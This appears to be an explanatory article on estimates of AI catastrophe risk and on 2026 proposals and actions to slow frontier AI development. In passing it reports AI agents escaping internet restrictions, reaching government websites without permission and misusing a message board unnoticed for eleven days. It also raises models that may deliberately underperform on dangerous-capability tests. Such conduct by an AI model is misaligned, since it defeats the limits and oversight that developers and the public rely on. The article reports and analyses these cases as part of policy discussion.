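|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that plans and understands its situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
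| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The estimate of about 5 per cent covers only misaligned AI that seeks power. It excludes, for example, biological weapons that people make with AI's help, which Jurkovic includes.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. His 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* suggests one reason an early estimate can be too low. People may accept an argument in the abstract but become worried only when they meet a capable system, and he wrote that his own gut feeling had lagged behind his reasoning. Someone who can foresee becoming more worried should raise their estimate now. Events since then also support a higher figure. A reader who now considers the first two premises practically certain, but keeps Carlsmith's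 other numbers, gets 9.9 per cent.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of calculation the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each stage and concluded that his overall chance was about 2 per cent. But a candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fourth should be higher. People also hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so a longer list tends to produce a lower overall probability. The list may also omit other routes to the same result.

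Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so they avoid the first mistake if he estimated them well. He acknowledged in the report that splitting the argument into many premises could bias the answer downwards. Splitting can also bias the answer upwards. If someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each an 80 per cent chance, multiplying them gives a 26 per cent chance of survival and a 74 per cent chance of disaster.

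Small errors also compound. If each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher and the last premise were certain, the product would be 13 per cent. If all six were ten points lower, it would be 1.6 per cent. Few people can tell a 40 per cent chance from a 50 per cent chance on questions like these, so the calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for choosing between 2 and 13 per cent.

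### Do the estimates deserve any weight?

In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor criticised such estimates, arguing that the people who give them have no special knowledge of the risk. They had made the case at length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no earlier cases and no comparable theory, so they must rely on personal judgement. No one can check how good that judgement is, because a forecaster can't build up a record of predicting extinctions.

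This is a strong objection to treating 10 per cent as a measurement. It also applies to Carlsmith's calculation, because all six inputs are judgements. Employees of AI companies know things outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave. That helps them judge some premises, such as how soon powerful systems will arrive, but it helps much less in judging whether people could recover from a failure.

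People who defend using such estimates reply that governments have to act on judgement anyway. A government that leaves AI companies alone is also making a judgement, namely that the risk is small or that intervention would do more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend action, favouring policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Amodei had taken a similar view of regulation before their September criticism, though he is much more worried than they are. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that some government action will be needed, but that it should be simple and impose as small a burden as possible. He warns that rules can backfire and grants that companies sceptical of the risks might be right. He also sees a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be justified.

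A rough probability is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a safety rule would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and its drawbacks are as bad as a 0.3 per cent chance of that catastrophe. The rule is worth having if the risk is above 3 per cent. Hubinger, who says the risk is more than 10 per cent, and Soares, who says it is at least 95 per cent, would both support the rule, while most superforecasters would oppose it. More precise estimates from worried researchers would not change this decision, but good evidence that the risk was below 3 per cent would.

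Miron, an economist, argues from the record of past warnings. In 1946 a committee of scientists led by Einstein warned that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization", and they have not. That counts against the word "surely", just as reaching superintelligence without a disaster would count against Soares's near certainty. But avoiding disaster is much weaker evidence against a moderate risk. If nuclear war had a 1 per cent chance each year, the world would still have had a 45 per cent chance of avoiding it for 80 years.

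### What readers can infer

The estimates are good evidence that many well-informed people consider an AI catastrophe a serious possibility. They are weaker evidence of how likely it is, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety, and those with the highest estimates get the most attention. Jurkovic's letter to his family made news, including in the Hindi press, because his estimate was high, and the press would probably have ignored a similar letter from a METR researcher who put the risk at 2 per cent.

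The next few years will test his forecast only slowly. Suppose a reader now thinks that Jurkovic and a sceptic who sees no risk are equally likely to be right. If the risk is the same each year, Jurkovic's view implies an 83 per cent chance that 2027 ends without humanity being destroyed or disempowered, and the sceptic's view implies 100 per cent. That outcome should lower the reader's confidence in Jurkovic from 50 to about 45 per cent, and the same outcome at the end of 2030 should lower it to about 33 per cent. But if companies or governments have substantially slowed AI development by then, humanity's survival will be little evidence about his forecast, which assumed no slowdown.

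## Proposals to slow frontier AI

Jurkovic forecasts even odds, assuming that nobody substantially slows frontier AI down. A slowdown means deliberately reducing the pace of development, up to a full pause. Between July and November 2026, employees and chief executives of AI companies called for a slowdown, and two members of Congress proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed work on new models, but no US federal law required them to.

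### What each proposal would slow

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. The signatories wanted an "option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter and, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

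Six weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow down now. They would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one. He proposed three steps. Each company would admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders from an organisation such as METR who have about the same access as employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, with government help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

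On 30 November he turned this into an outline for a US law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its elements. Companies would assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The newest element is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help develop its successors.

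This wait would limit how fast AI models can help build their successors. A chain of ten models, each helping to build the next, contains nine waits. At 90 days each, the chain takes at least 27 months, however fast the models work. At 14 days, the period Anthropic has adopted for itself, the minimum is about four months. Researchers could still use older models to work on the next one during the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier and exempts safety research. Someone therefore has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety research.

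OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's. It would limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and companies could relax the limits as their safety methods improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the main test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the models.

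Christiano proposes pausing work on algorithms until companies can protect their models and secrets. This would stop the kind of progress that an intelligence explosion depends on most, while companies could keep buying chips and selling the models they have.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

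The ban's scope depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. The sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. The summary that MeriTalk quotes also covers AI that only matches people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that some existing models meet this second definition.

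Yudkowsky and Soares want every country to stop developing frontier AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose an international treaty to supervise AI chips, and suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI methods, and they want governments to be ready to destroy illegal data centres by force.

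| Proposal | What it would slow | Who would act | Start and end | How outsiders would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee letter | Nothing yet | US government, with other countries | If a slowdown becomes necessary | With tools still to be developed |
| Amodei | New frontier models and their use in AI research | Companies, then Congress, then other governments | Now; each model waits until it meets the requirements | Embedded evaluators, audits and a regulator |
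| OpenAI | Models too far ahead of people | Frontier companies | At each threshold, until safeguards are sufficient | Capability scores and tests of monitoring |
| Christiano | Better algorithms | AI companies | Now, until models and secrets are secure | Would require access to the companies' research |
| Sanders and Casar | All advanced AI for a time, superintelligence for good | Congress and a new department | On passage; the pause ends once rules are in force | Federal monitoring |
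| Yudkowsky and Soares | All work towards superintelligence | Governments worldwide | As soon as possible, with no fixed end | Supervision of chips |

### How delay could lower the risk

Slowing AI development reduces the risk only if people use the extra time to make progress on safety. Amodei wants to use it for alignment, testing, better day-to-day operations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. He believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

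He did not think so in 2023, when thousands of people called for a six-month pause. The models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act as agents, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study and try to correct. But a critic could reply that if a superintelligence differs from today's models as much as these do from those of 2023, two years of research on today's models may teach researchers little about it.

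Security is a simpler case, because engineers already know how to do much of the work. Anthropic says delaying its next model helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests the company had a large backlog of security work.

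Extra time also gives testers a better chance of seeing rare or slow failures. In July, OpenAI's agents used their main message board for eleven days before staff discovered what they had done. Anthropic's 14-day wait is only three days longer than that. A wait of 60 or 90 days would leave time to notice such a problem, find its cause in the training and check the fix.

Governments need the most time. A new department has to hire experts before it can review models, and a treaty takes years to negotiate. If one company slowed down for a few months, its engineers would therefore benefit much more than lawmakers would, unless the lawmakers had already prepared.

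### Rivals who continue

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, although both would gain if both cooperated.

An invented example shows when this is true. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down. The risk of catastrophe is 3 per cent if both slow down, 8 per cent if only one does, and 10 per cent if neither does. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points, getting ahead as a gain of 10 and falling behind as a loss of 10. The table gives one company's expected points.

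| | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | −3 | −18 |
| Company continues | +2 | −10 |

Whatever its rival does, each company scores higher by continuing, so both continue and score −10 instead of the −3 they would get if both slowed down. If getting ahead added only 4 points and falling behind subtracted only 4, a company would score −4 by racing against a rival that had slowed down, which is worse than the −3 it would get by slowing down too. It would still want to race if its rival raced, so embedded evaluators could solve the problem by showing each company that the other had slowed down. With 10 points at stake, the companies also need a penalty for continuing. A fine worth more than 8 points would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did.

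The leading companies may differ about which case they are in. Amodei and Altman have both offered to admit evaluators, which suggests they value trust. But OpenAI also says common standards are needed so that cautious companies are not put at a disadvantage. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei now thinks only a law can make every company comply.

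No American law binds Chinese developers. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them, so a year's pause in the United States alone could erase that lead. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He prefers a moderate slowdown, with export controls to limit the chips China can buy.

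Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, especially if it is judged by whether China would push the frontier much further by itself. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included China. Amodei's other reasons against a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would apply even if China joined. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can do this, or of how he would find out that he was wrong.

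Others would negotiate with China first. Fithian, the statistician who criticised Wang's post, wants companies to stop training frontier models immediately while the US seeks a deal. Common Dreams reports that Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, says China is worried about these risks too. An agreement would serve both countries if each feared losing control of its own AI more than it feared falling behind the other. But tighter export controls could make an agreement harder to reach, because Chinese officials may see the controls as the real purpose of a slowdown.

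### Stolen models

Christiano wants companies to improve their security first, because a theft during a slowdown could wipe out a careful developer's lead. In the interview with Patel, he also doubts that the companies assess and manage risk well enough to notice when things begin to go wrong. An early pause would give them time to improve their security and risk management while there was less to steal.

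One objection is that protecting against theft by a determined government could take years, and rivals would not wait that long. But companies can make theft harder sooner. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers. Secrets are harder to protect than weights, because a researcher can remember an important idea and take it to another employer. Christiano's condition for ending the pause is therefore stricter than it first sounds, and companies would need to agree on how much risk of theft to accept.

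### Stockpiled chips

A pause can also lead to a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose that every year companies double their stock of chips and better algorithms triple what they can get from each chip. If they stop training large models for two years but continue both investments, their first training run afterwards could use 36 times as much effective computing power (4 × 9). Without the pause, they would have made the same gain in smaller steps and could have studied several models along the way. The larger jump is a serious drawback if the main danger comes from how much models change between the last safe test and the first dangerous situation.

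The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. A pause that also stopped progress on algorithms would limit the increase to fourfold, and one that stopped chip purchases as well would prevent it. A regulator could also end a pause in stages. If it let companies double the effective computing power of their largest run every three months, a 36-fold increase would take about 16 months. Stockpiled chips are therefore a reason to plan how a pause ends, but they are a strong objection to a simple ban on large training runs.

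### When to pause

Companies and voters may accept only one costly pause. If that pause comes before the most dangerous models exist, they may have neither the patience nor the lead for a second one when it would be more useful. This is the best argument for preparing for a slowdown before starting one, as the employees asked in July. Mowshowitz supports their approach because governments and companies will not be able to coordinate in time if they wait to prepare until the danger is obvious.

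Christiano thinks waiting to slow down has its own risk, because a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would lose a lot by stopping. In the simple model of self-accelerating research, a one-month delay near the start sacrifices much less progress than the same delay near the end, so the company would be more tempted to continue as the danger increased.

Failed safety tests could determine when developers pause. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain work and other developers should pause related work. They would resume once they had analysed the danger and taken adequate precautions. This avoids pausing years too early, but models may recognise the tests or deliberately underperform on them. A developer would also have a reason to choose tests that its models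 could pass.

The conditions for ending a restriction matter as much as those for triggering it. AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence permanently, so even a proven method of controlling it would not lift the ban unless Congress changed the law. The bill would pause other advanced AI only until rules exist.

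### The cost of delayed benefits

A slowdown could lead to more deaths by delaying cures. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about six million more deaths.

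Six million deaths among the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today equal the expected deaths from a 0.07 per cent chance of everyone dying. A one-year delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. If the risk is 10 per cent, roughly Hubinger's estimate, removing less than a hundredth of it would be enough. If the risk is 0.38 per cent, the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022, the delay would have to remove almost a fifth of it.

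The calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour delay, and the poverty that economic growth could relieve, which would favour speed. It also assumes that a year's slowdown delays every medical benefit by a year. That is probably too pessimistic, because hospitals and laboratories can keep using existing models, which they have hardly begun to use fully. A permanent ban would do much more harm than a year's slowdown if people never found another way to obtain the benefits of superintelligence.

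Slowing AI development also gives someone the power to decide who may continue. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI start-up, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies to shape the rules in their own favour. Both concerns relate to the risk that a few people could gain control through AI, and both are reasons to divide a regulator's powers. If the law applied only to the most capable models, small developers would face little burden, but they could find it harder to become large ones.

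### Chips are easier to count than ideas

Governments can enforce limits on computing power more easily than limits on research. Few firms can make the specialised chips that frontier models need, and the data centres that house these chips are large and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can compare sales records with the chips they find, and satellites can help them spot undeclared data centres. Inspectors also have to know what the chips are being used for, because a company can use the same chips to run existing models for customers or train a new one.

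Inspectors can examine a data centre, but a better algorithm may be a few lines of code, and a company cannot prove that its researchers have stopped devising new ones. This makes Christiano's pause difficult to verify from outside, although evaluators with access to internal discussions and experiments might notice a large violation. Even companies that want evaluators hesitate to give them that much access. Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered the "employee-like access" it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

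Limits on chips become weaker as algorithms improve. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, according to the retrospective on Cotra's forecast. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then at that rate an equally capable one would take about 11,000 chips after two years, 1,200 after four and 140 after six. After about nine years, it would take only eight chips, which is how many Yudkowsky and Soares would let anyone keep without monitoring.

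A limit on chips would slow this decline, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Erdil doubts that AI could improve itself many times over on a fixed stock of chips. If he is right, the limit would restrain progress for a long time, but if Kokotajlo is right that it could, a company could comply with the limit and still have an intelligence explosion.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year, until it affected universities and ordinary businesses. They could also restrict research, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but then they would have to watch what scientists write and share. Chip controls therefore suit a slowdown of several years better than a permanent ban.

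OpenAI proposes to regulate capability directly, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. The measure would capture improvements in algorithms as well as in chips. But Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI also calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them.

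### What the companies did

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety work. The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The following week, Altman told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

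In late September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. One agent had escaped its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and others had accessed government websites without permission. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position. It was still unclear whether the pause had ended when Webtekno wrote about the company's proposal of 30 November.

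No incident prompted Anthropic's largest delay. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and says it will wait longer if its safety work is not good enough by then. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at twice the old pace, so six weeks now brings about as much progress as three months did before.

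The delay may have a smaller effect on Anthropic's long-term pace. Amodei acknowledges that smaller experiments continue and will make up for part of the delay, UA.News reports. If these experiments produce better algorithms, the model that starts training in January could be more capable than the one planned for November. Anthropic also released two frontier models earlier in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. It has since paused the general release of more frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

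Pausing releases does little to prevent a loss of control inside a company. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's September essay, said research was unlikely to slow down but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a powerful hacking model would keep it away from criminals, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

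Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's promises. Six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. They may be able to confirm that a training run has not begun, but they cannot make Anthropic extend the delay. The company's stock-market listing on 19 November also gives it a new reason to keep investors happy.

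Other companies have done less. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His example shows that a company can be cautious without an agreement, but without one, each company decides for itself when caution is worthwhile.

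### What governments did

Donald Trump opposes a slowdown. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the UN General Assembly in September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the same speech he ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so he may have meant AI in general. In June he had signed an order that lets developers share models with the government before release, a process that ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes as voluntary.

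On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force and does not commit any company to slow down. Its auditors could still be useful later, because a government that wanted to enforce a slowdown would need people who already knew how to inspect these companies.

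That same month the US and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, but neither government has accepted a limit on AI development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global rule-making.

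In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. The Democrats then won a majority, which takes over in January 2027, and Sanders wants it to pass a pause and a ban. His bill with Casar expires when the present Congress ends, so they will have to introduce it again. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

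Amodei's less drastic proposal has a better chance of becoming law, but it would face the same veto. He wants it to let states pass stricter rules and let people sue AI companies for harm. California already requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy that law and keeps a separate one for its own decisions. Lawmakers who want to slow AI would therefore have to specify what a company must do when its assessment finds a danger, and give someone outside the company the power to make it stop.
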